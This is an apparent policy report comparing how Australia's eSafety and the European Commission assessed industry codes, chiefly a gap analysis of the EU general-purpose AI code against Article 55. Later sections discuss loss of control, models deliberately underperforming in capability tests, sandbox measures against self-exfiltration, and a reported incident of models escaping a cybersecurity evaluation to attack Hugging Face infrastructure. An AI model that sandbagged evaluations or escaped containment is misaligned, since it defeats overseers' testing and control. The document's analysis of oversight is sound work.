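In July 2024 eSafety asked five associations for a second set of codes, this time to protect children from pornography, extreme violence and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It specified only that firms had to protect children from this material and give all users effective ways to limit their own exposure to it. Because it specified so little, eSafety published a position paper alongside the request that suggested specific measures.

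The associations submitted their drafts in February and March 2025, after two extensions. In April, Inman Grant told them that none of the drafts provided appropriate safeguards. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety receives final draft industry codes to protect children from porn*, she objected that the drafts relied too much on parents to switch on protections that should have been on by default, and that several important codes had no age assurance, meaning checks or estimates of a user's age.

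This second gap undermined provisions that looked sound on their own. A promise to filter search results for every child does little if the company doesn't know which users are children. eSafety had evidence that asking users for their age was not enough. The eSafety Commissioner's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) cites eSafety research which found that 80% of Australian children aged 8 to 12 were using social media, although most services set a minimum age of 13. An assessor therefore has to check what each provision depends on, as well as what it promises.

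Inman Grant's other main objection was about AI companions, chatbots that simulate a personal relationship. According to the April letter, the drafts did not sufficiently address sexualised conversations between chatbots and children. The associations sent revised codes on 20 May, and in June eSafety registered those for search engines, hosting companies and internet providers. It asked for more changes to the rest. The eSafety Commissioner's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes* records that the chatbot measures did not cover companion features on messaging or social media services.

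This was a gap in scope, and the structure of the codes made it easy to miss. The Act divides the online industry into eight sections, but a company can put the same chatbot on a website, in a messaging app or on a social network. Someone who read only the DIS code might have found its chatbot rules adequate. An assessor had to check how each code treated chatbots to find the gap.

The evidence of harm was weaker than it had been for file storage. In the eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety registers three industry codes to protect children from pornography*, Inman Grant cited "anecdotal reports" from school nurses that children as young as 10 were spending up to five hours a day with chatbots, sometimes in sexual conversations. These reports can't show how common the problem was, but eSafety didn't need a precise figure to object that the rules for a chatbot depended on where a company had put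 it.

The associations returned their final drafts on 4 July. Under the DIS code, the messaging code and the code for the core features of social media, a service that adds a chatbot must now assess the risk that children will use it to generate age-restricted material, which can include sexually explicit conversation. If the risk is high, the service must introduce appropriate age assurance. If the risk is lower, it must have systems that prevent the chatbot from producing such material.

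Companies still assess their own risk, as they did under the DIS draft that eSafety criticised in 2023. Under that draft, which was refused, a website that put itself in the lowest tier could escape nearly every duty. A company that now rates its chatbot's risk too low gains less, because it must still prevent the harmful output.

eSafety registered the remaining six codes on 9 September 2025, and they came into force on 9 March 2026. The total was nine because the associations had written two codes for social media, one of which repeats the rules on messaging. eSafety had threatened to write standards for any codes that still fell short, but this time it did not have to write any.

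eSafety's *Overview* explains the 2025 approvals in two sentences. The Commissioner considered that the codes provided "adequate improvements in safety measures" to better protect children and gave all users more control over what they saw. The Act's test is whether safeguards are appropriate, and a code can improve on current practice and still fail that test. The explanation does not cover how eSafety judged the remaining faults, so an outsider can learn much more from its 2023 refusal than from the approvals.

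## How did the European Commission assess the general-purpose AI code?

Australia's eSafety told the industry associations what was wrong with their drafts and gave them time to fix the problems before it ruled. The European Commission published a favourable opinion on the general-purpose AI code (C(2025) 5361) on 1 August 2025, 22 days after it received the final text. How much the opinion proves depends on what the AI Act required the Commission to decide.

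### What Article 56 requires of a code

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. As the article stood in 2025, the AI Office and the AI Board had to "aim to ensure" that a code covered at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. It requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties on systemic risk.

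The article lists some matters that a code should deal with:

- how providers keep their documentation up to date
- how detailed the summary of training data should be
- the type, nature and sources of systemic risks
- how providers assess and manage those risks, in proportion to their severity and probability.

A code should also have clear objectives and contain commitments or measures that ensure signatories achieve them, according to slides on the Act by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). It should take account of everyone with an interest, including the people AI affects. Signatories should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done and the results.

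The Act does not specify how good the measures must be. Data protection authorities and eSafety have to find a code's safeguards appropriate, but Article 56 refers only to whether the code "covers" the duties and to its "adequacy", and defines neither word. An assessor could check only that every duty has a matching commitment, or could also check that the commitments are strong enough to fulfil the duty. The requirement that measures ensure the objectives are met supports the stricter reading, but the Act does not specify which reading applies.

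### Assessment and formal approval

In 2025, the AI Office and the Board judged in an adequacy assessment whether the code covered the duties, and published their conclusion. The Commission could then approve the code by implementing act, a binding instrument, after a vote by a committee of member states. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, expected the Commission to do so.

The Commission issued only an opinion, and the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) has since abolished the second step. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate, but it now decides alone and seems free to find a code adequate even if the Board objects.

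Article 56 would also have let the Commission set common rules through a different kind of implementing act if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025.

The assessment is harder to challenge because the Commission issued only an opinion. Under the EU's treaties, opinions have no binding force and cannot be challenged through the ordinary court action for annulling EU acts. A campaign group would struggle to get a judge to review the Commission's reasoning, even if it thought the Commission had been as careless with the code as the SEC was with the clearing agency's figures.

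### The AI Office as organiser and assessor

The AI Office called for participants in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 joined the online opening session on 30 September. The office appointed the independent experts who chaired the four working groups and wrote the text. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks, and the AI Office coordinated the discussions and documented the outcomes.

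The experts published three drafts, in November 2024, on 19 December 2024 and in March 2025. Working group meetings on the second draft began on 13 January. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that comments on the March draft closed at the end of that month, and the next text it lists is the final one of 10 July. The code missed its May deadline, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025).

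The AI Office therefore helped run a process for ten months and then judged the result. By contrast, HAS consultants, who assess most harmonised standards, are not allowed to suggest wording to a committee. A regulator in the AI Office's position might also stop noticing a weakness that everyone in the working groups accepted months ago.

There are good replies to this objection. Article 56 gave the AI Office both roles, so the Office did not choose to combine them. The Office also has to enforce the Act, and a code too vague to enforce would make that work harder. And an assessor who follows the drafting can ask for changes before the code is final.

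eSafety also commented on drafts, but it published its comments. Someone who compares the three drafts of the general-purpose AI code can see what changed, but it is much harder to tell what the AI Office asked for and whether it got it.

### The Commission's reasons

The Commission found that the code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. It considered the code's objectives clear and its tools practical. The code has twelve commitments in three chapters:

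| Chapter | Duty in the Act | What the code provides |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Document the model and inform the companies that build on it | A standard form for documenting models |
| Copyright | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Five measures, including respect for rights holders' opt-outs when crawling the web |
| Safety and security | Evaluate models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models | Ten commitments, with appendices on types of risk and on mitigation |

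The transparency chapter is the easiest to assess. Annex XI of the Act lists the information that technical documentation must contain, and the Commission linked the code's documentation commitments to both sections of that annex. An assessor can therefore check the code's documentation form against the annex for missing items.

The Commission warned that joining the code does not replace a company's obligations under EU copyright law. Article 53 requires a company only to have a policy for complying with that law, so a company could adopt all five of the code's copyright measures, satisfy Article 53, and still lose a case brought by a novelist whose books it had copied.

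Digital Policy Alert reports that, in assessing the safety chapter, the Commission highlighted model evaluations, including simulations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The code requires companies to make these evaluations reproducible and transparent, and to use them in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The Commission also matched the commitments on serious incidents and cybersecurity to the relevant points of Article 55.

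This amounts to the early steps of a gap analysis. It's less clear how thoroughly the Commission tested whether the matching provisions were strong enough. CADE and Digital Policy Alert report reasons that come from the code's own text. Neither mentions a trial of the commitments at a company, a comparison with what developers already did, or outside research on whether the measures work.

The Commission could more easily check that the code did not go beyond the law. In its questions and answers on the final text, it maintained that the code creates no new obligations and does not extend existing ones.

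The code does not cover the Article 53 duty to publish a summary of training data. The Commission dealt with that duty in a separate template, which it published on 24 July 2025, according to Skadden's *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025). The gap is harmless because the Act requires the AI Office to provide a template. But a company that read only that the code covers Article 53 might not realise that it also had to publish the summary.

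### The missing performance indicators

Article 56 calls for a code's measures to include "key performance indicators as appropriate". An indicator might be the share of serious incidents that a company reports on time. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave some examples and said that indicators were still under discussion. The final code has no formal indicators.

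According to CADE, the Commission accepted this because it considered the reporting commitments, especially those on systemic risk, adequate for current implementation. Werner (2025) reports in *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* that the Commission also encouraged drafters of future versions to explore performance metrics and more reporting.

The words "as appropriate" allow the Commission to do this, and there is a reasonable technical case for it. There is no agreed unit for measuring how much a safeguard reduces the risk of, say, a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, a blog post by a non-profit that took part in the drafting, welcomed the approval but noted that research on metrics was unfinished. A bad indicator could also do harm. If the AI Office counted the safety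 tests a company ran, the company could run many easy ones.

However, this argument applies only to indicators of risk. The AI Office doesn't need new science to count the days between an incident and the report on it, or the models that an outside evaluator tested before release. The drafters could have included such indicators and left the harder ones for later.

Reports are a poor substitute for these indicators. The AI Office can learn from a report what a company did, but without an agreed measure it has to decide each time whether that was enough. Two companies can also report on the same commitment so differently that nobody can compare their reports. This makes it much harder for the AI Office to carry out its other task under Article 56, monitoring whether signatories achieve the code's objectives.

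The Commission apparently set no deadline with its encouragement. If the AI Office reviews the code at least every two years, as planned, the first review is due by summer 2027.

### The AI Board's assessment

The Commission noted in its opinion that the AI Board would assess the code separately. Both bodies had confirmed the code as adequate by the end of 1 August. The Commission's page on the Board links to the two documents but gives a single conclusion for both and mentions no disagreement between them.

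The Board's members may not have examined the final text closely together. The full Board met on 30 June 2025, ten days before the experts delivered the code, and did not meet again until 24 October. The members must therefore have agreed on the assessment in some other way, perhaps in writing. A written procedure can be careful, but it gives a member with doubts less chance of persuading the others.

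The Board's members knew the earlier drafts. Its subgroup on general-purpose AI was due to meet the chairs after both the second and third drafts. When the full Board discussed the third draft, members welcomed the recent changes, but several wanted more consultation with member states, according to minutes published by the European Commission.

The Board already knew the drafts, so it was better informed but less detached from the process. It also relies on the AI Office for its secretariat. It can still provide a useful check, because its members answer to 27 governments and have no particular reason to defend the AI Office's work. It would be easier to judge how useful that check is if the Board had publicly identified at least one weakness on its own.

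### Was three weeks long enough?

Twenty-two days is short compared with the time other regulators take. A HAS consultant normally gets five weeks to report on one standard. The EDPB took seven weeks to review the EU Cloud Code once it had a complete file, and eSafety took two months to review the revised codes it received in March 2023.

The AI Office had been following the code's development since 2024, well before 10 July. That is a convincing defence of its quick assessment for most of the text, but less so for whatever changed after the March draft, such as the late changes that some members of the European Parliament complained about. They also objected that the Commission had not consulted Parliament on these changes, IAPP reports. The AI Office presumably knew about the changes as they happened, but outsiders had only three weeks to find them and object before the verdict.

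The Commission was also under political pressure. Companies were pressing the EU for a two-year pause in enforcement, and the duties on general-purpose models were still quite vague, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog. It called the code a necessary step towards making the Act effective. Rejecting the code in August would have helped the companies' argument that the rules were not ready. This pressure helps to explain the speed of the assessment, but it does not show that the Commission lowered its standards.

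Verfassungsblog also reports that the Commission had informally promised signatories a year's grace if they did not carry out every commitment at once. The Commission was therefore assessing commitments that companies did not yet have to meet in full.

Critics can fairly say that the Commission judged only whether the code's text covered the statutory duties. A new code has no record of adherence, but eSafety faced the same difficulty and could still compare draft codes with what companies already did. Several AI developers had published their own safety policies by 2025, so the Commission could have checked whether the code required more or less than those policies. The published accounts of its reasoning do not mention such a comparison.

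*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a tool to help companies comply while external bodies develop technical standards. But the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems, so the code could be in use for a long time. This weakens another possible defence of a quick assessment, that a temporary code doesn't have to be perfect.

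### The code on AI-generated content

In 2026 the Commission and the Board assessed a second code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark such content so that machines can detect it, and requires the people and companies that use AI to label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. As with the first code, independent experts wrote it and the AI Office facilitated the work, which began in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*.

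The final text appeared on 10 June 2026. The Commission opened it for signature straight away (press release, European Commission, 2026), before either the Commission or the Board had assessed it. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission gave a favourable opinion on 8 July and the Board followed a day later. The Digital Omnibus had not yet appeared in the Official Journal, so the old procedure presumably still applied.

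The assessment took four weeks, slightly longer than in 2025. The Board was also in a better position to assess the code this time. According to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting*, the chairs had presented the second draft to the full Board in March. The Board met again the day after the final text came out.

The European Commission explains that the code clearly separates the measures that the law requires from those that are purely voluntary. This made the assessors' task easier, because they could ignore the voluntary measures when looking for gaps.

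The Commission assessed the code before finalising its guidelines on Article 50, which it published on 20 July, twelve days after its opinion. The guidelines changed the scope of the duty in places, for example by exempting AI-generated translations from marking. The officials who wrote the opinion may well have known about these changes, but companies and other outsiders had only draft guidelines to compare the code with at the time.

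The code does not cover all of Article 50. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that it omits the duties to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system and to inform them when a system is trying to recognise their emotions or sort them by biometric data. The Commission's opinion was suitably narrow, finding only that the code covers the paragraphs it deals with.

The Commission has been less careful in its publicity than in the official wording. The wording that Reed Smith quotes has the same caveat as the general-purpose AI code, that adherence is not conclusive proof of compliance. Yet when the Commission announced the first signatures, it described the code as a way to "guarantee and demonstrate compliance". A company that believed the announcement might not expect an investigation, but national authorities remain free to investigate signatories.

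The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. According to Faegre Drinker, the Commission and the Board concluded in their assessment that no single technique can currently meet all four requirements. The code therefore generally requires both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. For example, a screenshot removes an image's metadata, but a watermark in the pixels may survive.

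Two imperfect techniques may not meet all four requirements even when used together. Plain text is particularly difficult to mark because it cannot carry embedded metadata, and the code has simplified rules for it. The Commission could still find the code adequate because Article 50 requires marking to meet the four requirements only as far as is technically feasible. Article 55 puts no such limit on the duty to mitigate systemic risks, so a gap in the general-purpose AI code would be harder to excuse on the ground that nobody yet knows how to close it.

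## Does the general-purpose AI code cover the duties to assess and mitigate risk?

The Commission found that the code adequately covers Article 55, and anyone can check this because both texts are public. A gap analysis shows that the code contains at least one relevant commitment for each duty in the article. But the code requires less than the Act in a few places, and in many more it lets the company decide how much is enough.

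### The duties in Article 55(1)

Point (a) of Article 55(1) requires companies to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025), and to carry out and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. Point (b) requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. Point (c) covers tracking and reporting serious incidents, and point (d) covers cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

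Point (b) is too broad to compare with a single clause of the code. To assess a risk, a company has to identify it, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether that is acceptable. Only then can it tell how much mitigation it needs. The point also applies to risks from a model's development, release and use, so a code that dealt only with released models would not cover the whole duty.

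### The ten commitments

The code's Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments for meeting these duties. A company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for managing systemic risk (Commitment 1). For each model, it identifies the risks (2), analyses them (3) and decides whether they are acceptable (4). It builds safeguards into the model (5) and protects it against theft (6). It sends the AI Office a Model Report on what it found and did (7). It must also make particular people responsible for risk (8), report serious incidents (9) and keep records (10).

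The official text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), cites Article 55(1) for each of the first three commitments but doesn't specify a point within it. The matches below between commitments and duties are therefore based on the wording of the measures, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. The verdicts in the last column are an independent reading, not the Commission's. "Hard to check" means that an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had complied.

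| Duty | Main commitments | What the code requires | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate models with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools | 3 | Rigorous, state-of-the-art tests for each risk | Omission: no standardised protocol |
| (a) Carry out and document adversarial testing | 3, 7, 10 | Tests of safeguards under attack, with results in the Model Report | Discretion over depth |
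| (b) Identify systemic risks | 2 | Four set risks, plus any others the company finds to be systemic | Discretion over the others |
| (b) Decide whether risks are acceptable | 1, 4 | Criteria and a safety margin that the company sets and justifies | Discretion |
| (b) Mitigate risks | 5, 6 | Safeguards that make the risks acceptable | Discretion |
| (b) Deal with risks from development | 1, 4, 5 | Lighter tests during development, and a full assessment before release | Partial omission |
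| (c) Track and report serious incidents | 9 | A first report within 2 to 15 days | Hard to check |
| (d) Secure the model and its infrastructure | 6 | A list of security measures, or equivalents | Partial omission: some models are exempt |
| Supports all four points | 1, 7, 8, 10 | Framework, reports, named responsibilities and records | Hard to check from outside |

Companies also publish their own comparisons. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such a document can help an assessor find the evidence, but the assessor needs to test it like any applicant's own analysis.

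### Which risks a company must consider

The Act defines systemic risk broadly. The definition, as quoted in *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025), includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", if the harm can spread at scale.

The code requires every signatory to treat four risks as systemic:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
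- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company also lists other risks that might be systemic, drawing on examples in the code, and then analyses their nature and sources to decide which ones are. The examples include major accidents, damage to mental health, discrimination, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. A company can consider major accidents and conclude that the risk is not systemic, but it can't drop loss of control from its assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes both as part of a single catalogue.

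Suppose a company's new model can generate images, and the company lists child sexual abuse material as a possible systemic risk. It then observes that older and weaker models can produce such material too. Under the code, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the company decides that this risk doesn't qualify. The commitments on analysis, acceptance and mitigation then no longer apply to that risk. The company has to describe its identification process in the Model Report, but the code does not expressly require a reason for each risk the company rejects.

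This discretion comes partly from the Act, which defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced capabilities. The experts who chaired the drafting urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier models. A code that made every signatory treat discrimination as a systemic risk might have gone beyond the statute. But the code could still have required a short written reason whenever a company rejects one of the listed examples.

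Past practice suggests that companies will not voluntarily address many risks beyond the code's four. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of developers' published safety frameworks focus on CBRN threats, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. Only a minority cover unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. Several developers added harmful manipulation or misalignment in 2025, so the code's list is close to one the industry had largely reached by itself.

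### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

For each of the four specified risks, a company must define tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For other risks, the company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable and why this method works. It must add a safety margin in case its tests missed something, its safeguards fail or the model later improves. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

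The code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Gil Gasiola observed a few days after its publication that companies apply criteria they set themselves in advance.

Two companies with equally capable models could set different thresholds for strong safeguards. Company A requires them for any model that can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, while Company B requires them only for a model that can help an expert design a new one. If both models could help the student but not the expert, only A would have to add the safeguards. Both companies can have measurable tiers, a safety margin and a written justification. The AI Office might reject B's justification, but it could not point to a threshold in the code that B had failed to meet.

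The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers vary in how they define tiers and thresholds in their frameworks, how often they test, how much room they leave between a test result and a threshold, and what responses they plan. Some frameworks provide for deleting a dangerous model, while others provide only for pausing its development.

*Global AI Governance Overview* criticises the code for giving companies too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into a working system. The criticism is fair, but the paper overstates how strict the requirements are. It lists quantitative risk indicators as a requirement, whereas the final code lets a company estimate a risk as "moderate" or "critical" without giving a number.

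The usual argument against fixed thresholds is that they would become outdated. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) write that very specific rules become obsolete, while vague ones leave companies unsure what counts as compliance. The code's security commitment shows how a specific rule can become obsolete. It requires companies to protect their models against attackers including a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. That was a concrete minimum in 2025, but the same money buys a stronger attack as AI systems take over more of the work.

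This is a good reason not to fix every threshold for years, but a weaker reason to have no minimum at all. The drafters could have set a minimum standard of caution for signatories' biological thresholds and reviewed it every two years with the rest of the code. If that minimum became too lax between reviews, signatories would still have to justify their own thresholds, as they do now.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, agrees that fixed standards may be the wrong target but objects that companies decide both what to justify and how fully. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life that require a value judgement. Each company would report its decision on each point under the same heading. Company B could still choose a lax threshold, but anyone who read the two reports would see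 that it had.

Developers' safety frameworks can be compared even without such a list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in nuclear power, aviation, finance and other industries. This puts the frameworks on a common scale, though a developer might fairly object that nuclear engineers have had decades of accidents and near misses to learn from. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template framework that any company may copy, with separate sections for risk tiers, risk acceptance and estimates of when a model will reach a higher tier. If companies used the same layout, an assessor could find the differences much faster.

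A lax threshold also weakens the duty to mitigate. Commitment 5 requires safeguards that make the risks acceptable, but the company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. The code gives examples of safeguards, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, monitoring what users ask and limiting early access to vetted customers. Soder and Prović note that the code does not specify which safeguards a company must use.

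The code limits this discretion in two ways. Safeguards must withstand attacks, such as attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Under the code's recitals, companies should also use at least the state of the art in many cases, which the glossary defines as going beyond the practices companies generally accept. A company therefore can't defend a weak safeguard just by showing its competitors use it too.

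### How companies must test their models

Article 55 refers to standardised protocols, but the code does not provide or name any. The code requires tests to be accurate, reproducible and relevant to real conditions, and it mentions methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps a person with a task. The company chooses the methods and designs the tests.

The drafters could hardly cite protocols that did not exist, so immature methods are a good defence of the 2025 text, but that defence is becoming weaker. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It recommends a standardised format for reporting how much a model helps with dangerous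 biology. It also recommends a named response for each capability threshold, whereas the code currently asks only for a high-level description of the mitigations that each tier would require. GovAI accepts that some of its recommendations depend on new guidance or a revised code, but companies could adopt a common reporting format without waiting for better science.

The same report found that evaluations concentrate on the ordinary public version of a model and cover trusted access programmes less consistently, although these programmes can change the biological risk. The code gives an assessor grounds to object, because it requires companies to test a model under conditions that match its expected use. A test of the public version might not reveal what a vetted customer could do with a version that refuses fewer requests.

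The code is stricter about elicitation, the effort a company must make to bring out a model's abilities. Testers must at least match the skills of the people who might misuse the model, and must reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this rule with what eight developers report. For example, it records flexible computing limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts in some CBRN tests. An assessor needs such details because a low score may only mean that the testers stopped trying too soon.

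If a model refuses to help in a test of its dangerous abilities, the testers can't tell whether it could have helped. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra, assuming the model could have done what it refused to do. She regards this as a defensible value judgement that looks like a technical step. But OpenAI had less freedom than she suggests, because the code requires companies to give testers the means to identify and fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. A company that counted refusals as failures would struggle to justify that under the code.

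The commitment on adversarial testing is looser. The code mentions red-teaming only as one example of a test method. It does require a company to test its safeguards under attack, and to test them more thoroughly the more it relies on them. This makes sense for a model that would be harmless without safeguards, but a company that wrongly believes its model is harmless will also test the safeguards less. The Act does not make adversarial testing conditional on that belief.

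Companies must also have outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before release. These evaluators need relevant expertise, good information security and no financial or managerial dependence on the company. Under the code, at least 20 business days is long enough for most tests.

A company can do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than another, or if it looked early and failed to find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the search requirement as "reasonable efforts". The code is slightly more specific, giving the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It does not set a minimum fee. A company could offer poor pay or awkward terms and then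 truthfully report that nobody suitable had applied.

The AI Office can check this, but the general public usually can't. The company has to justify in its Model Report why it used the exception, so the Office can ask for the call and the replies.

The code also does not specify who the outside evaluator should be. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. That would not breach the code if another qualified evaluator had tested the model or one of the exceptions applied.

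### When a model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

The code relaxes some requirements for a model that is similarly safe to a "safe reference model", or safer, because a company releasing a small, cheap version of an existing model would gain little from repeating every check. The comparison is separate for each risk, so a model can qualify for relaxed requirements on cyberattacks but not on manipulation.

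The reference model must have gone through the code's full assessment, or have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. The company must know enough about the model, for example because it built the model itself. There must also be no reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm. The model's scores on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. And the company must not know of any other difference that could materially increase the risk.

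If the model qualifies, the company does not need to use outside evaluators for that risk before release or give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the Model Report updates otherwise required every six months for its most capable models. The company still has to assess the model internally.

This is a reasonable way to save effort, but a reference model from before July 2025 may never have had an outside evaluation. That matters less each year, because newer frontier models are too capable to count as similar to such an old one.

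The benchmarks measure what a model can do but not how it tends to behave. Two models might score the same on hacking tasks while one is much more likely to ignore its instructions. The code deals with this only through the condition on known differences, and a company that doesn't look for differences in behaviour will know of few.

The margins could also add up. Suppose Model 1 scores 60 on a benchmark and receives a full assessment with outside evaluators. Model 2 scores 61, which the company treats as a minor gain. The company completes its own assessment of Model 2 and then uses it as the reference for Model 3, which scores 62. The rule does not seem to require a comparison with Model 1. After several such steps, the company could be selling a clearly more capable model that no outsider had tested. The AI Office could object that the total increase was material, but the code would be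 clearer if it required every comparison to be with a model that outsiders had evaluated.

If the reference model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another reference model or carry out the checks it skipped. During that time, the newer model can stay on the market unless the company has other reasons to think its risks are unacceptable.

### Models that are still in development

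The code requires a company to carry out a full risk assessment at least before it places a model on the market. During development, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies, such as after a certain amount of training. These tests do not have to meet the code's standards for rigour or outside evaluation, but the company must do more if the results show that this is necessary.

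Developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training, so it would be unreasonable to expect a full assessment of each one. That reason does not apply to a finished model that a company uses only internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. Yet such a model may never reach the point at which the code clearly requires a full assessment and a Model Report. This seems a partial omission, since Article 55 covers risks from development as well as from release.

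Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's models escaped during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The code lists sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running a model, among its security measures, but their stated purpose is to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. An agent that attacks someone else's network without copying itself out causes a different kind of harm.

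The AI Office would therefore have to rely mainly on the general commitments. Loss of control and cyberattacks are among the four specified risks, and safeguards must be appropriate throughout a model's life. These commitments probably cover a poorly contained test, but they leave the company more room to argue about what safeguards would have been appropriate than a specific rule on containing agents would.

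### Incident reports and cybersecurity

The commitment on reporting incidents is one of the most precise in the code. A company must send a first report within 2 days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. It must send a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

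The deadlines start when the company becomes aware, or in effect has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. An outsider will rarely know when that was. The company does not have to file a separate report on a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, though it may have to update its Model Report. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. When a company reports no serious incidents, an assessor should remember that some incidents may not have to be reported.

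The code sets out specific cybersecurity measures, including encrypted storage, background checks and a register of every copy of an unreleased model. A company can use an alternative if it achieves the same objective and the company explains how, much as a cloud provider can under the EU Cloud Code. An auditor could check this part of the chapter more easily than any other.

However, a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that the public can already download. Article 55 has no such exemption. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But good security also protects a model from tampering, and someone who secretly altered a widely used model could do a lot of damage even if it was not the most capable one available.

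### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires a company to put specific people in charge of risk. The code adds this requirement, which is not in Article 55, because the other commitments depend on it. A company's head of research may be quicker to judge a risk acceptable if nobody independent of the product has the authority to disagree.

The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, examines how this commitment should be interpreted and what companies should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. This measure divides the work into four responsibilities: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance, which means checking that the system works.

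The measure lets a company allocate these responsibilities to suit its own structure. It also describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient, in which a board committee oversees risk and executives such as the head of research are responsible for the risks their work creates. A chief risk officer, or someone similar, monitors those risks and must not also run research or products. An internal auditor or equivalent reports to the board on whether the system is adequate. If a company chooses another arrangement, the AI Office has to decide whether it is as good.

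The study interprets the measure using its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, along with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It then turns the results into priorities for companies and a detailed checklist, which give an assessor specific items to look for. The Commission found the code adequate in 2025 and published this study on how to interpret it over a year later, which shows that the code left important questions open. That is normal for a new rule, but a company that wrote its framework in the meantime had to guess what the measure required.

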